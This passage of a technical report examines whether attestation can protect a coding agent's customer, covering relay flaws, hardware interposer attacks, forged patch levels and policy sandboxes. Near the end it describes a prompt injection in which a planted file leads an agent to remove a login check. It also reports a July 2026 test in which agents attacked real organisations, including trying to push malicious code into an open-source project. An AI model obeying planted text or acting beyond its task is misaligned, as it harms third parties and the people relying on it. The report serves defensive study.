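| Product | Date in 2026 | Flaw | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | March | Relay with an extracted key (CVE-2026-33697) | 7.5 |
| Contrast | July | Relay | 7.4 |
| Cocos AI | August | On TDX, the verifier can match evidence to the wrong session | 9.1 |
| Cocos AI | August | On SEV-SNP, the verifier can accept an empty data field | 9.1 |
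| Contrast | August | Generated policies miss some substituted container images | 9.0–10.0 |
| Privasys, five programs | September | Evidence not tied to the session | 7.4 each |
| Privasys, one of these programs | September | Diversion; a change between check and use | 7.4; 6.3 |

The draft cites 14 published records as evidence against attestation during the handshake, but some repeat the same flaw or describe problems that aren't specific to that design. Three are entries for the original Cocos AI flaw in different databases. Five describe essentially one mistake in five related programs from Privasys. Accepting an empty data field is a programming error that could occur in any protocol, and the Contrast advisory on substituted images concerns the policy for a sandbox's contents. The case against the design rests mainly on the ProVerif results and the relays that several vendors have acknowledged.

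Sardar and colleagues also compare the original flaw's score of 7.5 with the scores of hardware flaws, none above 5.9, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Two of the hardware attacks in the comparison have no score. Manufacturers exclude some physical attacks from what they promise to prevent, so a missing score doesn't mean an attack is harmless.

Developers have nevertheless started to abandon the design. In July 2026, the maintainers of the industry prototype archived it, and the proposers of the IETF draft withdrew it. In September, Privasys moved two of its programs to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI vulnerable.

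### Attesting after the handshake

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, an article from the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, accepts the findings but argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. The formal analysis supports this because it assumes that intact machines measure their software correctly.

In post-handshake attestation, the two sides complete the TLS handshake, then exchange evidence over the encrypted connection, so the evidence can include a value derived from the finished handshake. If an attacker has made separate connections to the customer and the sandbox, the values at the two ends won't match. In April, Sardar (2026) reported in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* that no attacks on this approach were known, although Sardar's abstract *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes the formal analysis of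 the approach as still in progress.

The drawback is the delay from an extra exchange of messages, which is partly why Sardar had earlier recommended attestation during the handshake. But the coding agent's job may last hours, and the customer may want new evidence at the end, after the agent has downloaded its packages. The two sides would then need post-handshake attestation anyway, unless they opened a new connection for every check.

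Another option is to attest first and then deliver secrets encrypted for the attested machine, as AWS's key server does. This stops an attacker who only forwards messages, but it fails if the private key has leaked, and it doesn't prevent a diversion. In the example with machines A and B, the attacker can put its own public key in the evidence it signs with B's key, and the customer will then encrypt the secrets for the attacker.

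### Holding traffic until the evidence arrives

Gu and colleagues designed TLSLatch, published in September 2026, for services whose owners don't want to modify their applications or TLS software. It ties the evidence to the number the server sends in the key exchange (the 19 in the earlier example), which is new for every connection.

1. The client sends its first handshake message as usual.
2. The server replies with its number. A program inside the confidential virtual machine notes the number and confirms that it came from an active connection on that machine.
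3. That program requests evidence containing a hash of the number.
4. A program on the client's computer holds back everything else the client tries to send.
5. If the evidence is valid and the hash matches the number the client received, the program releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards it.

An attacker who substitutes its own number can't get matching evidence. If it forwards the genuine number, the evidence matches, but only the sandbox can calculate the secret. Stealing the server's long-term signing key doesn't help either. The attacker would have to steal the private number behind that connection or control a machine that the customer's policy accepts. TLSLatch therefore doesn't stop an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine that the policy accepts.

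| | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a 1 KB request with TLSLatch | 6.09 ms | 13.04 ms | 10.53 ms |
| Extra time for 64 MB, compared with ordinary TLS | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

For the small requests, TLSLatch added between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds, mostly to produce the evidence. This delay hardly grows with the amount of data, because traffic takes its normal path after the check. However, the server could handle only about 270 new connections per second. A batch mode raised this to 2,894 by checking many connections together, but the oldest connection in each batch waited more than four seconds on average for confirmation. By then, the coding agent's customer's repository would already have been sent.

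The researchers tested TLSLatch only on confidential virtual machines with processors from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon. Their written security proof assumes that the software inside the virtual machine is trustworthy, and it excludes resumed connections. TLSLatch also conflicts with a principle held by Sardar and colleagues, that evidence must include a secret both ends share. It instead uses a public number and relies on measured software to confirm where that number came from. A formal analysis of TLSLatch could show whether this approach is enough.

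### Two sandboxes from one image

Two sandboxes that started from the same image have equal measurements, so even a perfect link between the evidence and the connection doesn't distinguish them. One of them could be a copy that an attacker started and configured.

*SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn et al., 2023) demonstrated such an attack on Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The targets included SCONE, a system for running ordinary programs in SGX. Suppose a user trusts a particular Python interpreter, and a key server sends the user's secrets to any enclave with that interpreter's measurement.

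The attacker starts the trusted interpreter in a genuine enclave but gives it a different script, which SGX doesn't measure. The script requests evidence with whatever the attacker wants in the data field. A second program, outside the enclave, contacts the key server and presents evidence that contains the program's own connection key. The key server finds the right measurement and the right key, and sends the secrets to the attacker. The script needed 33 lines of Python and 76 of C.

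This attack works without a stolen key or a hardware flaw. Putting a connection key in the evidence doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker controls the script that fills the data field. A coding agent's sandbox could have the same weakness if its image contains a general-purpose interpreter and accepts any configuration after launch.

SinClave prevents the attack by making each enclave's measurement unique.

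1. Before an enclave starts, the verifier creates a token that it will accept only once.
2. The program that starts the enclave adds a page of memory containing the token and the verifier's identity.
3. The processor measures this page with the rest of the enclave.
4. The enclave takes its configuration only from the verifier named on the page.
5. The verifier checks the measurement, marks the token as used, and sends the configuration and secrets.

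The verifier saves the state of the hash calculation just before the extra page and continues from there for each token, so it doesn't have to hash the whole program again. In the three-digit example used for measured boot, the register held 957 after the agent program. Adding token 123 gives 790, the last three digits of 31 × 957 + 123, while token 124 gives 791. The real calculation took 32 microseconds.

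Retrieving and checking the page added 26.3 milliseconds to each start. Three applications took 1.03% to 13.2% longer with SinClave. The verifier also has to hold the private key that signs the enclaves, so whoever runs the verifier must be trusted. If the customer runs it, they don't have to trust anyone new.

Gregor and colleagues suggested extending the method to confidential virtual machines but built it only for SGX. The coding agent's customer could get a similar effect by adding a single-use job number to the manifest. The manifest's hash in MRCONFIGID would then differ for every job, and the customer's verifier could reject any job number it had already accepted. The measured software would also have to refuse any configuration that the manifest doesn't cover.

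### Evidence of who owns the machine

A unique measurement identifies one launch of the software but not the machine it runs on, which could be in an attacker's office. People with physical access can extract attestation keys from some processors, so the customer may want proof that the machine belongs to an organisation that guards its hardware.

A report signed with AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) identifies the cloud provider whose machine produced it, but not the individual machine, because the key belongs to one provider instead of one chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that AMD intends the key for cloud providers and that it works only with SEV-SNP. A bank with its own servers would need another method.

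Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner vouch for its machines. As Sakurai describes them, the owner collects an identifier that also appears in Intel's certificate for the platform, and signs a statement containing it. The verifier compares the identifier in the statement with the one in the certificate. The method covers only Intel's SGX and TDX.

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, uses the same idea on processors from several manufacturers. An organisation issues a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. After checking the hardware evidence as usual, the verifier confirms that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate. An attacker can copy the public certificate but can't make another processor's identifier match it. Stealing that processor's attestation key doesn't change this, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the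 identifier.

The extra check added about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. An organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, and it must do so promptly when it sells or retires a machine. The identifier belongs to the processor, so an unrevoked certificate would remain valid wherever the processor went.

Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also mitigates relays. A relay against a well-designed protocol requires a leaked private key, and Sakurai assumes that only a physical attack could leak one, treating bugs in the workload as outside a TEE's scope. That assumption is doubtful for a coding agent, because the commands it runs might expose a key from inside the sandbox. The agent's customer should therefore require evidence tied to the connection as well as evidence of ownership.

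### Evidence of where the machine is

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a method that is meant to prove that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular provider's data centre. DCEA combines the processor's evidence with a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified.

An attacker could try to combine evidence from two machines by running the confidential virtual machine on their own computer and forwarding every TPM request to an uncompromised machine in the cloud. Both signatures would be genuine. DCEA compares the boot measurements in the TPM's registers with those in TDX's runtime registers to detect a mismatch. A match doesn't prove that the evidence came from one machine, because two machines that start the same image can have equal values in both sets of registers.

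DCEA therefore adds a stronger link for customers who rent a whole physical server. The server's physical TPM releases a virtual TPM's signing key only if the host has started the expected software, and the confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the matching public key in its own evidence. Rezabek and colleagues proved in a mathematical model that the protocol provides evidence of location even if the host's software is malicious, and built a version on Google Cloud. For ordinary rented virtual machines, the provider runs the virtual TPM itself, so the link depends on the provider operating it honestly.

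DCEA is slower than an ownership certificate. Sakurai cites the researchers' figures of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM.

All four methods add somebody to the parties that the customer must trust:

| Method | What it adds to the evidence | Hardware | Additional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | The cloud provider whose machines can use the key | AMD SEV-SNP | The provider's physical security |
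| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | The owner's records and physical security |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that manages the machine | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | The organisation's certificates and physical security |
| DCEA | The provider's data centre | Intel TDX so far | The provider's physical security and TPM certificates, and the TPM itself |

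An ownership certificate does little for the coding agent's customer if the signer is a party the customer already distrusts. If the agent's operator owned the servers, it would sign the certificate itself, and the customer would only have another promise from the operator. The certificate is more useful when the operator rents machines from a cloud provider that the customer trusts to guard its data centers.

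A customer who doesn't want to rely on any single owner could look for the machine in a shared registry. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also discusses, keeps a signed list that links processors to physical locations. Several independent organisations manage the list, and adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly checks, such as a visit by members to witness its location.

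## Can someone with access to the machine forge the evidence?

Someone who can open a server may be able to forge its evidence, which is why checks on the machine's owner and location matter. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The equipment costs about $1,000 or less, and no software update can remove the underlying weakness.

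### Why encrypted memory leaked

Current server processors encrypt a TEE's memory deterministically, so under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (its encrypted form). Sakurai identifies this as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

If one memory address in the coding agent's sandbox only ever holds "yes" or "no", anyone watching the memory traffic sees just two ciphertexts there. The encryption hides which ciphertext means "yes", but an observer who learns this once can read every later value at that address. Secret keys can leak in a similar way when a program handles them in small pieces.

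The encryption also can't show that data is current. If an attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its original address, the processor decrypts it as usual. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers protected against both problems, partly by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's server design gave up these protections to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Restoring the protections requires new hardware.

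| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | About $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Reads secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alters memory | No | Yes | No |
| Effect on attestation | Can expose SGX signing keys | Can expose SGX signing keys; falsifies SEV-SNP evidence | Exposes the key behind SGX and TDX evidence |

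Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) compares the two DDR4 attacks, and Intel (2025) acknowledges that both can reach SGX attestation keys. Earlier work had estimated that this kind of equipment cost around $170,000, which made the risk easy to dismiss. TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's kernel, which an operator that owns the machine already has.

Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack that also misdirected memory accesses. AMD responded to BadRAM by adding a startup check, and its attestation reports show whether the check finished. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM interposer can behave normally at first and redirect data later, so a completed check doesn't rule out the attack. Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its two latest server generations, as extra protection against misdirected accesses. That mode detects altered data but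 doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts, so it offers no obvious defence against TEE.fail.

### What a stolen attestation key can sign

On TDX, a platform key certifies the quoting enclave's signing key. Chuang and colleagues extracted the platform key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. They could then certify their own signing keys and use them to sign any report they liked, even on a computer with no TEE protection.

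The coding agent's operator could use such a key to answer the customer's nonce with the approved measurements, as the attacker did with machine B's key in the earlier diversion. The customer would then send the repository to an unprotected machine, even though the approved sandbox never started.

Defences against relays don't help, because the forger can tie the evidence to any connection. A single-use job number doesn't help either, since the forger can sign whatever measurement the number requires, but proof of ownership still works.

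An operator who only reads a running sandbox's memory learns about that one job and has to keep the interposer attached. But a stolen attestation key works on any computer and for any number of customers, so one key could produce false evidence for the coding agent's customer and all forty other firms. Each firm would see a valid certificate, and they would have to compare certificates to notice that every one named the same processor.

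A leaked workload can also do wide damage if it holds a secret that many machines share. Secret Network, a blockchain, gave the same master key to all the machines that process its transactions. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by reading one machine's enclave, without needing the attestation keys. An operator that gave every sandbox the same access key would run the same risk.

On AMD's processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. It did not obtain the attestation key, which AMD's design keeps out of main memory. The machine had ciphertext hiding, an AMD feature that prevents the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory, but it doesn't block a device on the memory connection. If the coding agent's connection key leaked this way, an attacker could carry out the relays described earlier.

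### Borrowed GPU evidence

A forged CPU report can also make genuine GPU evidence misleading, because the verifier relies on measured software in the confidential virtual machine to pass on the right GPU's report. Someone with a stolen Intel key can sign a CPU report that lists this software when it isn't running, and attach a genuine report from any GPU.

Chuang and colleagues ran two applications outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using evidence from a different computer. They targeted dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX, and one of the applications was a front end for a language model. They didn't need a key from the GPU because its report was genuine, but the report described hardware that wasn't used for the job. If the coding agent's model ran this way, the model's operator could read all the source code in the prompts.

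### Are physical attacks the chipmakers' problem?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel had said the same about WireTap and Battering RAM, citing a 2021 paper on the limits of its server memory encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

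In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues object more narrowly that server TEEs rely on a data centre's operator to protect the hardware, but many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is.

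Asad and colleagues side with the chipmakers and argue that the attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical access from their threat model. The chipmakers published this limit, so a careful buyer could have known about it. But the exclusion is awkward because many people buy the product for protection from whoever holds the machine.

AMD has sometimes fixed physical attacks that it considers outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such attack, for which the company released mitigations in December 2025 and gave verifiers a bit to check in the attestation report. Whether AMD addresses a physical attack therefore seems to depend partly on whether it can fix it in firmware.

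Whether this matters to users of the coding agent depends on who can reach the hardware:

| Arrangement | Who could attach an interposer | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| The operator owns the servers | The operator | The customer can't rely on the evidence against the operator |
| The operator rents from a cloud provider the customer trusts | The provider's staff | Little, if the customer also checks who owns the machine or where it is |
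| The customer distrusts the cloud provider too | The provider's staff | The customer can't rely on the evidence against the provider |
| The customer runs the agent in its own data centre | The customer's staff | The customer has to guard against its own insiders |
| An AI company hosts an evaluator's test | The AI company | Readers who distrust the company can't rely on the evidence |

Without the check in the second row, the operator could still forge evidence with a key from a server it owns. Intel also advises relying parties to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

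### Flaws that software can exploit

A malicious host can sometimes exploit deterministic encryption without opening the machine. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe Heracles, an attack on SEV-SNP in which the hypervisor moves a guest's encrypted memory to chosen addresses and learns about its contents from the resulting ciphertexts. They used it to recover encryption keys and passwords. AMD has since responded to attacks of this type by adding a launch setting that prevents the hypervisor from moving pages, and a verifier can require that setting.

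Other flaws come from mistakes in the processor's own code. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* reports that some Zen 5 processors lacked a check in their security firmware, so a host administrator could change how the machine routes certain memory accesses and potentially compromise a guest. In a more serious flaw, CVE-2024-56161, AMD's processors did not properly check the signatures on updates to their microcode (the updatable instructions inside the processor), so an administrator could load a malicious update.

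Manufacturers can fix such flaws with updates, but a dishonest operator has no reason to install them. The evidence therefore has to include the patch level, meaning the versions of the security firmware and microcode. AMD's report gives four:

| Version in the report | What it records |
|---|---|
| Current | What the machine is running now |
| Reported | The version that the signing key belongs to |
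| Committed | The oldest version the machine will go back to |
| Launch | What the machine was running when the sandbox started |

Suppose the coding agent's sandbox starts on Monday under version 7, and the operator updates the machine to version 8 on Wednesday. The current version is then 8, while the launch version remains 7. The reported version may also still be 7, because the machine can keep using its old key until AMD's certificate service issues certificates for the new keys.

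A verifier that requires a reported version of 8 would reject this machine, even though the operator has patched it. If the verifier still accepts 7, it also accepts unpatched machines. The verifier can't safely rely on the current version alone, because an attacker who controls flawed firmware could falsify it. The reported version is harder to fake because each version has its own signing key.

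Each of these versions contains a separate number for each component, and newer processors add a component. The verifier needs a minimum number for every component and has to read the fields differently for each processor family. The newest report format also lists which mitigations were active at launch and which are active now, because new firmware doesn't guarantee that a particular fix is active.

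### The delay before verifiers reject old versions

The microcode flaw shows how long the whole process can take. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025) reports that Google's researchers notified AMD on 25 September 2024, AMD had a fix on 17 December, and disclosure followed on 3 February 2025. Verifiers could not require a fixed version for the first 83 days because none existed, and most had no public reason to require it for the next 48. After disclosure, operators still had to update and restart their machines, and customers had to change their policies.

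AMD says some platforms also needed a firmware update before a guest could confirm the microcode fix in its attestation report. A customer that raises the minimum version it accepts too early may lose access to properly run machines.

### When the patch level is forged

AMD designed its keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not expose the keys of newer firmware. In simplified form, the processor starts with a secret seed and hashes it repeatedly:

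key material for version n = the seed after 255 − n hashes

Version 8 gets material that has been hashed 247 times, and version 7 gets the same material hashed a 248th time. Anyone with version 8's material can therefore compute version 7's, but nobody can reverse a hash to go from 7 to 8. An attacker who breaks into version 7 can sign only as version 7 or older, and verifiers can reject those versions.

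This protection fails if someone obtains the seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack combined an old flaw in the start-up code with missing write protection on the fuses that store the seed. An attacker with the seed can forge reports for every firmware version, including ones AMD has not released yet, so requiring a minimum version no longer excludes a compromised machine.

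AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first part of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second part needed no action because it depends on the first. But the host chooses which firmware to install, and Shen and Qin assume that an attacker can reinstall a version from before the fix. Up-to-date firmware protects an honest operator's machine from an outsider, but it doesn't protect the coding agent's customer from an operator who reinstalls old firmware, takes the seed, and signs reports that show the latest version.

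The customer could refuse all evidence from Milan processors, since the report identifies the processor's family and model. It could also accept evidence only from individual processors that it knows are controlled by trustworthy parties.

The manufacturer can also revoke a certificate so that verifiers reject its key, even though the key's signatures are mathematically valid. But someone must first discover the theft, and a machine whose key was extracted using TEE.fail can still have Intel's best status. Sakurai points out that the manufacturer may also take time to publish the revocation after the theft is discovered. Even a prompt revocation can't recover a repository that the customer has already sent.

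### If the signature algorithm fails

All these attacks obtain a key from a particular processor, but a mathematical break in the signature algorithm would let an attacker forge evidence without access to any processor. AMD signs its reports with ECDSA P-384. The public key can be calculated quickly from the private key, but nobody has published a practical way to do the reverse. The earlier key-exchange example relies on a similar problem, but its numbers are so small that anyone can recover the customer's secret 6 by trying powers of 5 until one leaves the remainder 8.

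If someone could solve the full-sized problem, they could calculate a processor's private key from its public certificate. If the method also worked on the manufacturer's root key, they could issue certificates for processors that don't exist. Requiring the latest patch level would not prevent this, and neither would repeating a test on several manufacturers' TEEs if they all used vulnerable algorithms.

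On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether any attestation signature is affected. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They recommend moving to the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. Those standards cover key exchange and signatures, which suggests the weaknesses are in public-key algorithms of the kind attestation uses.

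Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, backed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but Intel, AMD and NVIDIA were not among them. A cloud provider can upgrade its own services, but it can't replace a chipmaker's attestation keys. Amazon has more control over Nitro because it signs Nitro's attestation evidence itself, although it would still have to replace its long-lived root certificate.

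### Post-quantum attestation keys

*MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the non-profit research organisation MITRE found post-quantum key exchange already shipping while post-quantum signatures lagged. The coding agent's customer might therefore get a connection that resists future eavesdroppers but still rely on an older type of signature to identify the machine at the other end.

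Switching to a post-quantum attestation key doesn't protect the signatures that the processor uses to decide which firmware to run. An attacker who could forge a firmware signature could install firmware that reports false measurements, and the post-quantum key would then sign them. *Post-quantum cryptography* (Stevens, 2026) quotes Dell executives warning that manufacturers must secure the root of trust before attackers can forge firmware signatures. On AMD's Milan processors, the code that checks the first firmware is permanent, so AMD can't update that check on chips it has already sold.

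The evidence format may also have to change. AMD's whole report is about 1 KB, but the smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes.

The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standards, published guidance in August 2026 that defines what makes a TPM ready for post-quantum cryptography, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026). Buyers can check a TPM against that definition. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing products as it phases out SGX in favour of TDX. Such a plan could cover connections, firmware or attestation keys, so a buyer should ask about each one.

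If an algorithm fails in 2030, an attacker could forge a report and date it 2026, which also puts stored evidence in doubt. An auditor could still trust a genuine report from 2026 if someone had recorded its hash in a public log before the failure and the log's own protection still held.

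## Does knowing the sandbox confine what the agent does?

Even if nobody has forged or relayed the evidence and every measurement matches, the coding agent's customer knows only which program controls the agent and which rules it started with. The agent's behavior also depends on its model and on everything the model reads.

### Equal measurements, different actions

Suppose the customer gives the agent one job on Monday and another on Tuesday. The firmware, kernel, agent program, tools, system prompt and egress rules are the same on both days, so the launch measurements match. On Monday the agent reads the bug report, finds the faulty line, runs the tests and returns a fix. That evening, a stranger contributes a documentation file to the repository, claiming in one paragraph that project policy requires AI agents to remove a certain login check. On Tuesday the agent reads this file while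 looking for another bug, and removes the check as part of its fix.

The repository hash in the manifest described earlier does change between the two jobs, but it would also change if somebody corrected a spelling mistake. The customer approved Tuesday's hash because it belonged to their own repository. To discover the attack, somebody would have had to read the new paragraph and recognise its purpose.

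An agent can behave differently across runs that start from the same input. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July 2026 attack in simulation, they added a section to Mythos 5's notes that explicitly told it not to attack. The model complied in 22 runs and attacked in three. All 25 runs began with the same notes, so a hash of the model and its notes would have been identical in each.

Changing the model makes a much larger difference. The researchers ran eight models through the same 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. The coding agent's launch measurement doesn't normally cover the model, so its operator could replace a model that rarely does this with one that often does, and the measurement would stay the same.

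### What an attested policy can limit

An attested policy can still strictly limit what the agent does. If a measured firewall allows connections only to the package server, and the agent can't change the firewall, it can't send the repository to a stranger's website, even if it reads instructions to do so. It also can't open another firm's files if they aren't in its sandbox. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement, but the agent can still do harm through channels the customer has approved.

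| Permission | What the policy can prevent | What the agent might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Reading other firms' files | Copy confidential code into a permitted message |
| Run commands in a working folder | Changes outside that folder | Weaken a test so that a bad fix passes |
| Contact the package server | Contact with other addresses | Put information into its requests |
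| Send text to the model's provider | Use of another provider | Include an access key in the text |
| Return a proposed fix | Direct changes to the customer's repository | Propose a fix that contains a security flaw |

The operator can narrow most of these channels, but can't close the last one because the customer is paying for the fix.

More elaborate rules can depend on what the agent has already done. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox from AWS that sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. All four write to a shared history, so a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Another rule might let an agent submit code only after the tests pass. The network checkpoint can also hold the real access keys and give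 the agent placeholders, so that an agent tricked into revealing its keys reveals only the placeholders.

These rules would have stopped Tuesday's agent only if one of the tests covered the missing login check. Strands Box doesn't record the use of files that its owner makes directly available to the agent, so a rule about customer data would miss any customer data in those files. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the design requires users to trust more code, including complex interpreters, and that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. The preview version runs only on Apple computers, so the coding agent's operator could not yet run it inside a TDX or SEV-SNP machine.

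### The AISI test of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 test in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the model developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test, in the worst case by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI found that no agent had broken out of its sandbox.

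Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

If AISI had attested every sandbox, including its egress rules, the evidence would have confirmed that internet access was on, as AISI intended. A verifier could not have used that evidence to tell a run in which the agent attacked somebody from one with the same settings in which the agent kept to its task, and would have had no reason to stop either.

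In some runs, AISI had set up the task prompt incorrectly, and the agent wrongly believed that it could not succeed without exceeding the intended scope. If a manifest of measurements for each run had included the prompt's hash, investigators could have sorted the runs by prompt and compared them. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

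Attestation is more useful when internet access is a mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) contrasts AISI's deliberate choice with three incidents in which a misconfigured third-party test environment gave Claude models internet access. Anthropic found these incidents by having an agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and a later review of that set uncovered a fourth incident. A signed record of each sandbox's actual network connection would have let Anthropic list the affected runs without searching transcripts.

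AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, three days after the agents' first unsanctioned actions, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI concluded that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made these changes by October and could resume most of its testing.

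Controlling what an agent does on an approved site is harder than listing approved addresses. A site that hosts open-source code, for example, lets visitors download tools but also submit code and message strangers. To allow only downloads, a gateway has to decrypt each request and check what it would do.

Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations suggest that such barriers matter more for some models than for others. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not carry out an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their written reasoning. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of zero may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of attacking, and the researchers warn that models like it could misbehave more often where attacks are easier. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm even if the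 model behaves unexpectedly.

### From a program's identity to its behaviour

Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to attest something closer to behaviour. In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed semantic remote attestation. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as covering higher-level properties of a program instead of only its code. A trusted virtual machine for a language such as Java runs the program, examines it and reports whether it has a given property. The verifier identifies the virtual machine by its measurement and relies on its reports. This approach could also avoid some of the trouble that updates cause, because a harmless update may leave the property unchanged.

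"This program connects only to the package server" is a suitable property because the virtual machine can check every connection. Nobody knows how to write a check that recognises every harmful fix, so "this agent never weakens the customer's security" is not a suitable property.

Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code. C-FLAT, a system for small embedded devices, introduced it in 2016. It divides a program into blocks, and protected software updates a hash whenever the program moves from one block to another. A verifier then compares the result with the values for legitimate paths. This catches attackers who exploit a memory error to make genuine code run in the wrong order, which a launch measurement can't reveal because the code hasn't changed. One of the test programs controlled a syringe pump, where the number of times a loop repeats determines how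 much liquid the pump delivers.

Suppose the coding agent's program has three blocks, which receive a command (011), check it against the rules (022) and execute it (033). With the three-digit formula used for measured boot, the legitimate path gives 011, then 363, then 286. If an attacker makes the program skip the check, the values are 011 and then 374, which the verifier rejects.

On both Monday and Tuesday, however, the agent's edits pass the check and the program executes them. Both paths end at 286 because the program handles every command as data and runs the same code whatever the command does. Attesting the path through the model's software would not help much either, because a language model performs almost the same sequence of calculations on any text of a given length. The text's meaning is in the numbers being calculated.

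### How AEGIS attests an agent's actions

In November 2026, Li and colleagues proposed AEGIS, a system that checks the agent's actions directly on computing clusters, where many researchers share machines and storage. They consider an authorised agent that hostile text has taken over. Its login is valid, its user has permission to read the files, and the cluster has to allow its encrypted connection to its language model, through which it can send data out.

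AEGIS gives each agent a constraint profile, a signed list of what its job requires. Profiles cover data, network use, tools, running time and other resources, and exchanges with other projects or agents. A simplified profile for the coding agent might look like this:

```yaml
job: 48213
data:
  read_write: [/project/billing]
  deny: [/home/other-users]
  max_read: 200 MB
network:
  allow: [packages.example, models.example]
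  max_sent: 5 MB
tools: [python, pytest, git]
execution: {max_time: 2 hours, max_memory: 16 GB}
sharing: {other_agents: none}
```

Users can write a profile themselves, start from a template, or have a language model derive one from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one. It then repeats the following steps while the job runs.

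1. A probe in the kernel records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, connects to an address, sends data or starts a program.
2. Every second, a collector on the same machine signs a report. It lists the files accessed and the amount of data moved, and includes a hash of the process's state.
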